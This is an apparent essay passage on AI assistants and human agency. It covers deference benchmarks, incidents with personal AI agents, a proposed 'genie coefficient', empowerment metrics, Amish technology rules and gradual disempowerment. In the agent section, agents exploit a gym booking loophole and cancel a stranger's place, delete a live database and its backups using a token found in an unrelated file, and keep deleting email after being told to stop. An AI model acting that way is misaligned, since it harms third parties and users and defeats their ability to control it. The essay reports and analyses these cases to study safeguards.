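The benchmark's most debatable rule is that an assistant loses points for making an important decision for the user. In a typical test, the user asks the assistant to decide something such as whether to quit a job, says that they will act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding themselves, such as stress. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that following the assistant's decision would make users less truly the source of their own actions. But handing over a decision is also a choice, and refusing the request puts the developer's idea of agency above the user's.

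Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. They don't count it as disempowering in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority.

Raz's theory of authority supports this position. He argued that people do well to follow an authority if they would then act more successfully on the reasons they already have than if they used their own judgement. Ines wants cheap insurance that covers her flat. If an assistant is better than she is at comparing policies, she serves her aims by letting it choose. Raz later added an exception for cases where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Making peace with her brother may be one of these. An assistant could write a more graceful apology than Ines,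 but her brother presumably wants to know that she is sorry, and he would learn less about that from a message she merely approved.

Frankfurt's account is more permissive. In the Claude conversations, some users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. If they did this gladly and wanted to be people who did it, they would pass his test, as the Deferential Wife does. Oshana would ask whether they could take back control. Someone who consults an assistant about everything for two years may still be free to stop, but may no longer trust herself to decide without it. This risk is a reason to prefer deference that covers a limited area and leaves the person able to judge the results.

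Even limited deference should rest on some evidence that the adviser is good. A patient can rely on her doctor's training and licence, and on professional rules that oblige the doctor to act in her interest. Ines has to rely mostly on her own impression of the assistant's past answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to advice that flattered them, and many thought it objective, so her impression may be least reliable on personal questions. She may freely decide to trust the assistant while being badly informed about whether it deserves her trust.

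She could get better evidence from outside the conversation. Before asking, she could write down what she thinks, then see whether the assistant ever disagrees with her. She could also describe the quarrel as her brother would and compare the two answers. If each answer favours the person giving the account, she has learned not to leave this kind of decision to the assistant.

An assistant could also respect Ines's request without taking the decision away from her. When she says she is too tired to decide and wants an answer, it could recommend ringing her brother, give its reasons, and add that it has heard only one side. It would probably lose points on the benchmark for making any recommendation, even though she asked for one and can still choose not to follow it.

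## Personal AI agents: instructions carried out too literally

A chat assistant can draft an apology to Ines's brother, but she has to send it herself, whereas a personal AI agent could send it for her. An agent combines a language model with tools such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment, and it can work through many steps towards a goal without checking back. Ines can see a chat assistant's mistake before it has any effect, but she may not learn of an agent's mistake until the agent reports that the job is done, and the mistake may harm someone who never agreed to deal with an AI.

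OpenClaw, a free program released at the start of 2026, put such agents on many home computers. It works with AI models from several companies, and users give it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. A commentator in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) named three risks: access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside world, and exposure to untrusted content. OpenClaw combines all three, so a stranger who hides commands in an email might get it to pass on private files. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, said in February that it was "simply not done yet". In the incidents below, though, the agents were working for their users and no stranger interfered.

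### A place on a waiting list

Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The agent found that the gym's booking system didn't enforce the limits shown on its website, and it reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent described this as a test of whether the system checked who was cancelling a reservation. The system didn't, so Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

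Some retellings exaggerate what happened. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Andrew took first place, but the agent's own message, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), puts him third. All the accounts are based on what Andrew told ABC News in Australia, which published the story on August 10, 2026. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), published a notice about the case the next day, but the notice cited the ABC's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. When Schneier (2026) shared the story on his security blog, in *AI Genie in the Wild*, one reader distrusted it because it came from someone with a financial interest in overselling AI.

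If the story is accurate, the agent's mistake was to treat Andrew's question as a request, as people do when someone asks whether they can pass the salt. It wasn't really taking him literally, because he had asked whether something was possible, and the literal answer was yes or no. The agent then tested whether the cancellation would work, and the only way to do that was to cancel. Andrew's one chance to intervene came after the first booking, which had shown him that the agent would go around the gym's rules. The person at the top of the list had no such chance, and nothing in IBTimes UK's account suggests that anyone told them why they had lost their place.

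### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, described the incident on social media, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes him at length. Willison names the same model in the gym case, so the two incidents are weaker evidence about agents in general than incidents involving different models would be.

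The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it used a token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it also allowed deletions. Railway's system did not require confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume, so a single command deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data.

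When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its actions even if the explanation is false. The agent also quoted one of its standing rules, which banned destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a database at Railway, but any programmer would have understood that it applied even more strongly to a more destructive action like that.

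Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions a third incident, in which an AI assistant kept deleting a Meta executive's email although the executive repeatedly told it to stop. Engadget gives no details, but the case illustrates a weakness of spoken or typed orders to stop, which the model has to interpret like any other instruction. Removing the agent's access to the account doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. Carey's argument for a separate shutdown module applies here too.

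| | What the user asked | What the user probably meant | What the agent did | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Whether it could move him to the top of a waiting list | Find out if there is an acceptable way | Removed the first person on the list | Andrew, after the first booking; the booking system, with a simple check |
| PocketOS | A routine task | Do it without touching live data | Deleted the database and its backups | Railway, by asking for confirmation; Crane, had he known what the token allowed |
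| Inbox | Stop deleting email | The same | Kept deleting it | The executive, by cutting off access |

### The genie coefficient

Engadget wondered whether Andrew should have asked for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". People don't normally phrase requests that way, and listing more exceptions would not have protected him either. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposed measuring how often agents carry out instructions too literally, so that companies would compete to improve. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality.

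The coefficient's definition varies from essay to essay. The original article defines it as the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) defines it as the gap between people's words and what they mean by them. *AIs as Modern Genies* defines it as how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. The last version seems right, because nearly every request has a gap between words and meaning, which a good assistant closes.

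Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of genie. The first follows the wording of a request but not its intent, like an agent that deals with spam calls by changing your phone number. They name it after Dionysus, who granted King Midas his golden touch. The second, the golem, achieves the intended result but causes harm in the process, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat. An agent that merely makes a mistake, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, isn't a genie, and neither is one that an outsider has tricked.

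By these definitions, Andrew had a golem. The PocketOS case is less clear, because *AIs as Modern Genies* lists it as one in which the AI completed its task, but Crane doesn't say that the agent completed anything. The agent guessed wrong about which data it was deleting, which looks more like ordinary failure.

To measure the coefficient, Schneier and Raghavan would give agents tasks in isolated copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. People would then judge whether each agent did what a reasonable person would understand the request to mean. The score would weight failures by harm. Suppose that in 100 tasks one agent takes ten shortcuts that each do one unit of harm, and another takes a single shortcut that does 50. The second agent fails less often but does five times as much harm. The test would also have to record whether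 agents finish their work, since an agent that refused every task or asked endless questions would otherwise get a perfect score.

Schneier and Raghavan want to test each model with several harnesses, their term for the ordinary code that gives a model its tools and sets how freely it can act. This is sensible, because the same model may be harmless with one set of tools and reckless with another. They report no results yet. Their claim that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what people mean is slightly too strong, since HumanAgencyBench already scored assistants on whether they ask for missing information. But it tested conversations, so it couldn't have caught an agent cancelling a stranger's reservation.

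A harder problem is that nobody can observe what Andrew meant, whereas the Gini coefficient compares incomes with a known standard, an equal share for everyone. Another of Schneier's readers asked why Andrew was alarmed when he had asked to move up. The question is fair, because nobody gets from fourth to first on a waiting list without passing three people. Andrew may have been wondering about a legitimate kind of priority, or he may have half hoped for another loophole, having just heard about one. Judges would probably agree that he didn't want to throw anyone off the list, but they might well disagree about whether he wanted the bookings months ahead.

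The reasonable-person standard is also based on what most people would mean, so it will sometimes be wrong about an individual. An agent that followed it would poorly serve the imaginary user who would give up money for palindromes.

The standard could matter in court. Schneier and Raghavan suggest holding users accountable for the plain intent of their requests and treating any violation of that intent as the AI's misbehaviour. That would have helped Andrew, and IBTimes UK notes that the relevant Australian offences already require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. But Jonathan Armstrong, a lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, expects that people will usually be responsible for what their AI does, sometimes "even if it took you by surprise".

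### Approvals, permissions, questions and undoing

In a survey of 2,000 British adults reported by TechRadar, 27% preferred AI to prepare things and wait for their approval. Another 23% would let it carry out routine tasks and ask about important ones, and 34% weren't comfortable with AI having any control.

Approving every step can take more time than the agent saves, though it sounds like the safest option. Willison once asked an agent to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web app. According to Schneier and Raghavan, the agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, rebuilt the faulty page and set up a local server before it found the bug. Willison had asked for none of these steps, and approving them one at a time would have been tedious. If Ines's agent needs 30 steps to book a class and she spends 15 seconds on each request, she spends seven and a half minutes on a booking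 she could probably have made herself in two.

She will therefore start approving requests without reading them, much as people click through cookie banners. Bainbridge's argument about lapsing attention gives a reason to expect this. If Ines reads one request in five and one of the 30 is harmful, she has at most a 20% chance of catching it. She would do much better if the agent asked only before it spent money, affected another person or did something irreversible. The wording also matters, since she might approve "Cancel reservation 4471?" without a thought, but surely not "Remove another member from the waiting list?"

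Asking only about risky steps fails if nothing recognises them as risky. If the PocketOS agent's account is right and it mistook live data for a test copy, it would have classed the deletion as safe. A confirmation request from Railway, which knew what the volume held, wouldn't have depended on the agent's guess.

Limited permissions work even when nobody is watching the agent. A token that could only manage web addresses couldn't have deleted a database, whatever the agent tried to do. Ines could give her agent a payment card with a £50 limit, or let it read her email but not delete it. Setting limits takes some effort at the start, and they prevent the agent from doing some jobs. People also have to know what they are granting, and Crane, who runs a software company, says he didn't. At the gym, tighter permissions would have helped only if the gym had set them, because its own system let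 any member's software cancel anybody's place.

A few clarifying questions are less of a burden than constant approvals. In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to ask only while it is uncertain about what the person wants, so an agent that is wrongly certain won't ask. The assistants tested in HumanAgencyBench were weak at asking clarifying questions, though newer ones had improved, so people probably shouldn't rely on an agent to recognize when it needs help.

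Reversible actions require the least effort from the user, who has nothing to do until something goes wrong. An agent can move email to a folder that empties after 30 days, or hold a message for ten minutes before sending it. Backups kept away from the live data would have reduced Crane's crisis to an afternoon of routine work. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and some actions are hard to undo. For example, the agent at the gym could cancel a stranger's place but could not restore it.

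Narrow permissions and reversible actions seem the best place to start, because they work even when Ines is busy or bored. The agent can then ask for her approval before the few remaining steps that could hurt someone, and she is more likely to read the requests if she sees only one a week.

### Can perfect obedience reduce agency?

All these remedies are for cases where an agent does something its user didn't intend. Some AI safety researchers argue that even an AI system that always did what people intended could leave them with less agency. Their argument is mainly about systems far more capable than today's, but a small example shows how it works.

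Suppose Ines likes four restaurants equally, and her agent orders dinner on Fridays. To save her trouble, it suggests the one she has used most, which she can always decline. Each suggestion makes her a little fonder of that restaurant and lowers the chance that she picks one of the other three by a tenth of its current value. Over 20 weeks, that chance falls from 75% to about 9%. The agent never disobeys her, and she is happy with every meal. She *feels* in control because she confirms each order.

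According to this argument, machines help form people's intentions, so it is a mistake to treat those intentions as fixed targets. A more accurate model of Ines wouldn't solve the problem, and might worsen it by making the suggestions harder to refuse. Proponents therefore want AI systems to assess their effect on people's agency separately from how well they satisfy people, and to count the loss of future options as a harm.

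A system that evaluates only one decision at a time would miss the combined effect of its suggestions. Each Friday's suggestion gives Ines a real convenience in exchange for a tiny loss of variety, and she might accept every one of those trades but dislike the overall result. One objection to a separate rule protecting people's choices is that people value having choices, so a system with an accurate model of what they want would protect those choices anyway. This seems right in principle, but the system would have to consider the decisions together.

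A second objection is that settling into habits isn't the same as losing agency. Ines may be glad to spend time on her mother instead of thinking about dinner. Raz asked only for an adequate range of options, and Ines can still order from any of the four. An agent penalised for every narrowing of her habits would be tiresome, because it would keep proposing restaurants she no longer cared about. The argument is weak where a person can change course next Friday and strongest where the lost options are hard to get back, as when someone lets an agent handle all contact with her friends for years.

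### Counting the futures a person can reach

If intentions are an unreliable target, an assistant could instead try to increase what its user is able to do. Researchers measure this with a quantity called empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the user's actions can carry about what happens next. In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, empowerment equals log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of different states the user can reach within a set time. A user who can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and each doubling of *N* adds one bit. The assistant can try to increase this number without working out which state the user wants.

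Many experiments use a variant called effective empowerment, which is based on how people behave rather than on everything they could do. Ines can still reach four restaurants for dinner, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits. Her effective empowerment starts at 2 bits but falls to about 0.6 after 20 weeks, because her choices have become so predictable. A habit therefore counts as a loss only under effective empowerment.

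Both measures are flawed because they count states without weighting them by value. Raz's Man in the Pit would gain one bit if someone doubled the number of trivial things he could do. The measures also leave out everyone but the user.

Suppose Ines's building has a laundry room with ten slots a week. By the time she remembers to book, only four are free. Eight of the ten suit a neighbour, who books on the first day. Ines then gets an agent that maximises her empowerment. As soon as the list opens, it reserves eight slots so that she can decide later. The two remaining slots both suit the neighbour.

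| | Ines's reachable slots | Ines's empowerment | Neighbour's reachable slots | Neighbour's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 4 | 2 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| Agent reserves eight slots | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Agent asks Ines first and books one | 10 | 3.3 bits | at least 7 | at least 2.8 bits |

Reserving eight slots gives Ines one bit and takes two from her neighbour, even though Ines will wash her clothes only once. The last row shows that this loss is avoidable. If the agent asks Ines to choose when the list opens, she has more options than the eight reserved slots gave her, and her neighbour loses at most one slot.

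Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often a helpful assistant harms a bystander in this way. They used five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, where a simulated user and a bystander each walked towards their own goals and a trained assistant tried to help only the user. The assistant either maximised the user's effective empowerment or inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment over the next three moves with its empowerment when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each row below.

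| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27 to 96% therefore comes from giving the most powerful assistant two different objectives. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze them to stop it. The assistant that maximised empowerment had assumed from the start that the bystander moved randomly, so it had less reason to freeze them. In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander stuck in a corner because freeing them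 did not help the user.

The figures in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues define any drop below the random assistant as disempowerment. If the table also counts every drop, an assistant that affected bystanders purely by chance would score about 50%. On that reading, 27% is a fairly good result and 96% is far too high to be chance. The simulated bystanders also never adapted, whereas Ines's neighbour would soon complain or get an agent of his own.

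To fix this, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the laundry room, this assistant wouldn't hoard, because hoarding would lower the total from 5 bits to 4. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached noticeably fewer of their goals. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each one can do.

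Few people would choose an assistant that sometimes puts the neighbours first if a rival product promised to get them the slot, so bystanders may be safer relying on the shared booking system than on other people's agents. A rule that each flat can hold only one laundry slot at a time would stop the hoarding, whatever Ines's agent was trying to maximise. A check on who was cancelling would have protected a stranger's place at Andrew's gym.

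## The Amish: deciding as a community which technology to admit

A limit of one laundry slot per flat works only if every household follows it, including those whose agents could get them more. Amish churches make rules of this kind about cars, telephones and electricity. The Amish are a Christian group with roots in the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), put their number at more than 300,000 across 31 US states and eastern Canada.

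The Amish use more modern technology than many outsiders think. Nolt opens with an inventor who refuses to own a mobile phone but has a patent and a shop full of state-of-the-art machines. Michigan Public (2013) described an Amish shop in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, with a propane-powered forklift and cordless drills. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who has written several books about the Amish, told its reporter that they don't share the common assumption that newer technology is better. According to Elizabethtown College, where Kraybill taught, the Amish reject televisions outright but don't consider technology evil in itself. They fear that, without limits, it will wear away their traditions and absorb them into the society around them.

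### How a district decides

Each of the nearly 2,200 church districts makes its own decisions. A district has about 16 to 20 households, a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Its rules, the *Ordnung*, are almost always unwritten. Members review them twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote.

The community does much of its deciding between these meetings. Nolt gives the example of a district that bans telephones in the home without settling how far from the home a phone must be. Somebody puts one in the workshop, and the neighbours watch the effects. Months or years later, the practice may have become normal, or the church may ask the owner to give it up. Members also watch how technology affects other Americans, using them "as an experiment", as CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* puts it.

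Wetmore argued in *Amish Technology* (2007) that the Amish choose technologies that reinforce their values, such as humility and equality, and that they also keep some, like the horse and buggy, to set themselves apart. According to a summary on the website Peaceful Societies, Wetmore quotes a minister who said that his church tries to find out how an invention "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church".

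Amish communities often admit a technology but limit where people use it or who owns it. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, so he depends on somebody else to travel far. Rules are strictest in schools, looser in homes and loosest on distant building sites. Many carpentry shops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, and one minister joked that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. Unlike a socket, which would power anything a family brought home, a compressor limits what they can run, much as narrow permissions limit what an AI agent can do.

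### From the kitchen to the end of the lane

Telephone companies competed hard for farmers in Lancaster County at the start of the twentieth century. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) quotes one advertisement: "To have a telephone is to live." Amish households installed telephones too, but neighbours could listen in on shared lines, and gossip led to a series of conflicts. In 1910 the households collectively disconnected. According to Nolt, the church concluded that a telephone strips a conversation of body language, dress and silence.

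The Amish still saw that a telephone could be useful, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, where they could make calls without having dinner interrupted by a ringing phone at home. Some of these arrangements survive. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2024) describes a farmer in Maryland who shares a landline, two minutes' walk from his house, with two other families. Some Amish shops advertise that the best time to call is between 6:30 and 7:00 a.m., when the owner stands by an outdoor phone.

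The compromise didn't satisfy everyone. Umble writes that the telephone disputes separated some members from their churches. A magazine article quoted in Humanist's *thoughtful deliberations on technology* claims that a fifth of the membership left, but it dates the split to the 1920s, well after the 1909 and 1910 debates Umble describes.

### Mobile phones, and then ChatGPT

In the early 1990s, Amish builders began using mobile phones at sites that had no landlines yet. This seemed a small extension of the old rules until the phones gained cameras, texting and, after 2007, fast internet access. In 2014, parents in Lancaster asked an Amish businessman to talk to their teenagers about the dangers. He argued that people can't consistently make good choices on their own, and that a phone in a pocket hides their choices from those who could help.

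Several communities looked for a phone without this drawback. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement where about 100 building crews set out each day. Its "black-box phone" was an ordinary landline handset attached to a box that connected to the mobile network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It couldn't send texts or go online, it was awkward to carry, and the whole crew could hear each call. Nolt found that members of some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had exchanged their mobile phones for a similar box from a mainstream phone company.

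These substitutes haven't settled the matter. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who sells computers to the Amish, says he is "pretty sure there is going to be a big split" in Lancaster County over smartphones.

Some Amish technology rules already fail to keep AI out. Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old in Holmes County, Ohio, belongs to a church that bans smartphones. When he had to research an excavating machine, he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. The ban didn't prevent this because it covers a kind of device, and the service works over an ordinary phone call.

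Few Amish people use AI so far. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Most users keep it at work, so the old division between shop and home still limits their use. "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff", one of them says in Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. The division doesn't prevent all personal use. A minister, Daniel Wengerd, had ChatGPT help with a love letter to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

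### Can anyone refuse an efficient technology?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul would have expected the Amish to lose this struggle. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean all methods developed for efficiency, from machines to management. He argued that when some people adopt a more efficient method, their competitors have to adopt it or fall behind, and that the method then creates problems only more technique can solve. If both claims are true, technique develops by its own logic, and people merely approve whichever method is most efficient.

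A shopkeeper who answers the phone for only half an hour a day is a counterexample if he stays in business, and many do. Tenner (2005) reported that Lancaster County had 1,600 Amish-owned businesses and that the Amish population was doubling every 20 years.

But the Amish do face the pressure Ellul described. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in Holmes County, says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Hoover has watched communities adopt his offline computers, grow dissatisfied with their limits, build their own versions and gradually move onto the internet. This is almost exactly how Ellul thought one technique leads to another. The Amish show that a group can refuse an efficient method when its members refuse together and their customers tolerate it, but their example doesn't show that the group can keep refusing once those customers order only online.

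The American political theorist Langdon Winner blamed inattention more than efficiency. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he argued that technologies rearrange daily life much as laws do, but that people treat technologies as neutral tools and ask only whether they work. People therefore "sleepwalk" into arrangements that later govern them. The Amish also believe that technologies rearrange daily life. One of their publications, which Nolt quotes, calls the car "hardly wrong in itself" but blames its free use for scattering families. Because the Amish think about such effects beforehand, they are good evidence that people can avoid sleepwalking.

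The Amish do have an advantage over a whole society, though, because they can let their neighbours try something first. They also sometimes adopt technology without deliberating. Hoover admits he never asked his church for permission to sell computers. People who worked five to ten miles from home brought electric bicycles into Holmes County, the bishop David Kline explains in Amish America's *Ohio's Amish Country*, and his church allows them. Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* reports that Mart Miller, another bishop in the area, told Forbes that some parents no longer own a horse and buggy, so their children won't learn to drive one. He expects the bicycles to lead eventually to cars.

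### Whose purposes should a tool serve?

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, would have understood Miller's worry. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that a good tool lets people pursue their own purposes, as often or as seldom as they like, without obliging anyone else to use it. Some tools lose this quality as they spread. Once shops and jobs have moved apart to suit drivers, even people who would rather walk need a car. Illich concluded that societies should limit such tools before people depend on them. In *Energy and Equity*, he put the critical speed for transport at about 15 miles an hour. Amish buggies travel at 10 to 12, while e-bikes can reach 20 or 28.

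The Amish rule on cars is about as close as any community has come to Illich's proposal. The telephone is a harder case for him. He considered it a good tool because anyone with a coin could call whomever they liked and talk business, declare love or pick a quarrel. The Amish of Lancaster County restricted it for much the same reason, to protect the community's purposes, sometimes against the caller's own. So the Amish support Illich's claim that some tools create dependence, but they don't accept his view that a tool is good if it serves its user's own purposes.

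The philosopher Albert Borgmann was concerned with the activities people give up when machines do the work for them. His example in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) is the wood stove. Somebody had to chop the wood and somebody had to tend the fire, and the stove brought the family together in one room. Central heating provides the warmth from hidden machinery, without the work or the company. Borgmann argued that devices generally make a good easier to obtain by hiding how it is produced, and so remove the skill and effort that once connected people to the world and to each other. He wanted people to protect some activities that still require skill and effort.

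Amish life partly supports Borgmann's account, which explains their use of horses better than their choices about phones. The young man who can't chat to an AI in bed goes home to ride a horse or feed chickens, and the letter Daniel Wengerd's wife received was more eloquent but less his own. But the Amish also buy gas grills and propane refrigerators, which spare them much work, and the black-box phone hides its circuits as thoroughly as any smartphone does. They object to smartphones mainly because they hide the user from everybody else.

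### Changing the design

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg was more hopeful. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argued that several designs are usually technically workable and that the choice among them depends on whose interests count, so people whose interests were left out can press for a different one. One of his examples is Minitel, a French network of home terminals from the 1980s. The telephone authority meant it to deliver information, but users turned it into a way to send each other messages.

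The black-box phone and Hoover's computer are good evidence that other designs are possible. The computer has word processing, spreadsheets and accounting but no internet, music or games, and every unit has the same programs. Hoover has sold it since 2004 and estimates that he now sells about 400 a year. It is less clear whether these products show the *democratic* pressure Feenberg hoped for. Hoover designed the computer after meetings with interested businesspeople, and some communities responded by banning it. The Amish have also made products for themselves without changing the phones and computers that everyone else buys.

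### What one person can't choose alone

Individuals can't get some benefits of the Amish rules by acting alone. Suppose a district has 20 households, and a phone at home is worth 2 to each. Each phone also takes 0.2 from every other household, because people visit less. Whatever the others do, a household gains 2 by getting a phone, so all of them get one. Each then loses 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 because of the others' phones and ends up at −1.8. Suppose also that a phone is worth 6 to one member, a widow who lives alone, and that a shared booth provides half of a phone's benefit without reducing visits.

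| | Most households | The widow |
|---|---|---|
| No phones | 0 | 0 |
| A phone in every home | −1.8 | 2.2 |
| A shared booth | 1 | 3 |

If the district bans phones, most people are better off than if everyone had one, but the widow is worse off. With a booth, everyone gains. These numbers are invented. The booth is worth much less to the widow if she can't walk to the end of the lane in an emergency. Whether a rule respects people like her depends on whether they can get it changed or escape it.

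Amish members can do both only to a degree. Votes are equal, but all the leaders are men, and a bishop sets the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore one already happening. Nolt mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive, but Ems reports that communities strictly enforce gender roles. She sees phones owned against the rules as a sign that people are free to adapt, not that they are exploiting loopholes. But she interviewed about 30 "thought leaders", and one of her closest contacts, who used a smartphone and Facebook, was a minister. People with less standing may have less freedom to adapt.

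Leaving is harder because members promise at baptism to obey the *Ordnung* for life, and those who break the promise risk excommunication and shunning. They make the promise knowingly, and Tenner cites Kraybill's finding that more than 90% of young people accept baptism. That could reflect contentment, but it could also be an adaptive preference, since a young person who refuses has to make a living elsewhere with little formal education. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

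A community's control can reduce a member's autonomy even while it gives her something she values. A woman who promised at 20 to live without a smartphone, and who wants one at 40, may have to choose between the phone and her family. By Raz's standard, that threat looks like coercion, even if her promise was sincere. But the community's rule also gives her a real option, an evening when nobody expects her to be reachable, which she probably couldn't have if each household decided for itself.

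### What others could copy

In *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, Newport recommends judging technologies by one's values, as the Amish do, without adopting Amish values. Ems also doubts that outsiders could adopt the whole model. A large society has no single idea of a good life to judge a device by, and it shouldn't adopt shunning.

Small groups can still borrow the procedure. Ines's colleagues could agree to keep their group chat silent before nine in the morning for three months, then vote on whether to continue. A colleague who disagreed would have to accept the silence, but she wouldn't lose her family over it. The one-year bans on generative AI in New York and Los Angeles schools also have the advantage that officials must reconsider them when the year ends. Groups could also decide separately about home, work and school, or accept one function of a device without the rest.

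This last choice often depends on the manufacturer. Governments can help by requiring companies to sell or maintain versions without certain features, as European law does for feeds without profiling. Each group would then be free to set its own rules, and a person who disliked them could join a different group or none.

Even a united group has little influence over a service it doesn't run. Lewis Wengerd's church can decide which phone he carries, but OpenAI decides how ChatGPT answers when he calls.

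## Public constitutions: asking citizens how an AI system should behave

When Lewis Wengerd calls ChatGPT from his flip phone, he gets OpenAI's default style of answer. Ines gets the same default, but she can change some of it, such as by telling the assistant to stop flattering her. Suppose her brother, who has kept the default, asks the same assistant about their quarrel. It assures him that he was right, so he waits for her to apologise. Ines can't change the advice he gets by adjusting her own assistant.

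A default is therefore closer to a public rule than to a private setting. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, asks the model to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because the model's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

Some effects result only from many people's combined choices. If one accountancy firm gives its trainees' work to AI, hardly anyone outside the firm notices, but if every firm does so, there will be few experienced accountants in ten years. Ines cannot reverse that by changing a setting on her phone.

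### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many such choices could cost humanity its influence over its own future. Their argument concerns whole societies, unlike the disempowerment within single conversations that Sharma and colleagues measured. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
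2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Power in one system buys power in another, so the losses spread.
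6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people have money to buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI replaces that work, much less money will reach households, so businesses will have less reason to make what people like.

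Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. If it neglects its schools until wages fall by a tenth, it loses 8 units. If taxes on AI companies' profits supply 90 of the 100 units and wages only 10, the same neglect costs it 1 unit. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which an automated force might not do.

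Culture has had a similar safeguard. A community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to fail, and the idea usually disappears with it. But AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep such an idea going without a healthy human community.

All of this could happen without an AI system disobeying anyone. It could also look like prosperity, because people might grow richer while making a smaller share of economic decisions.

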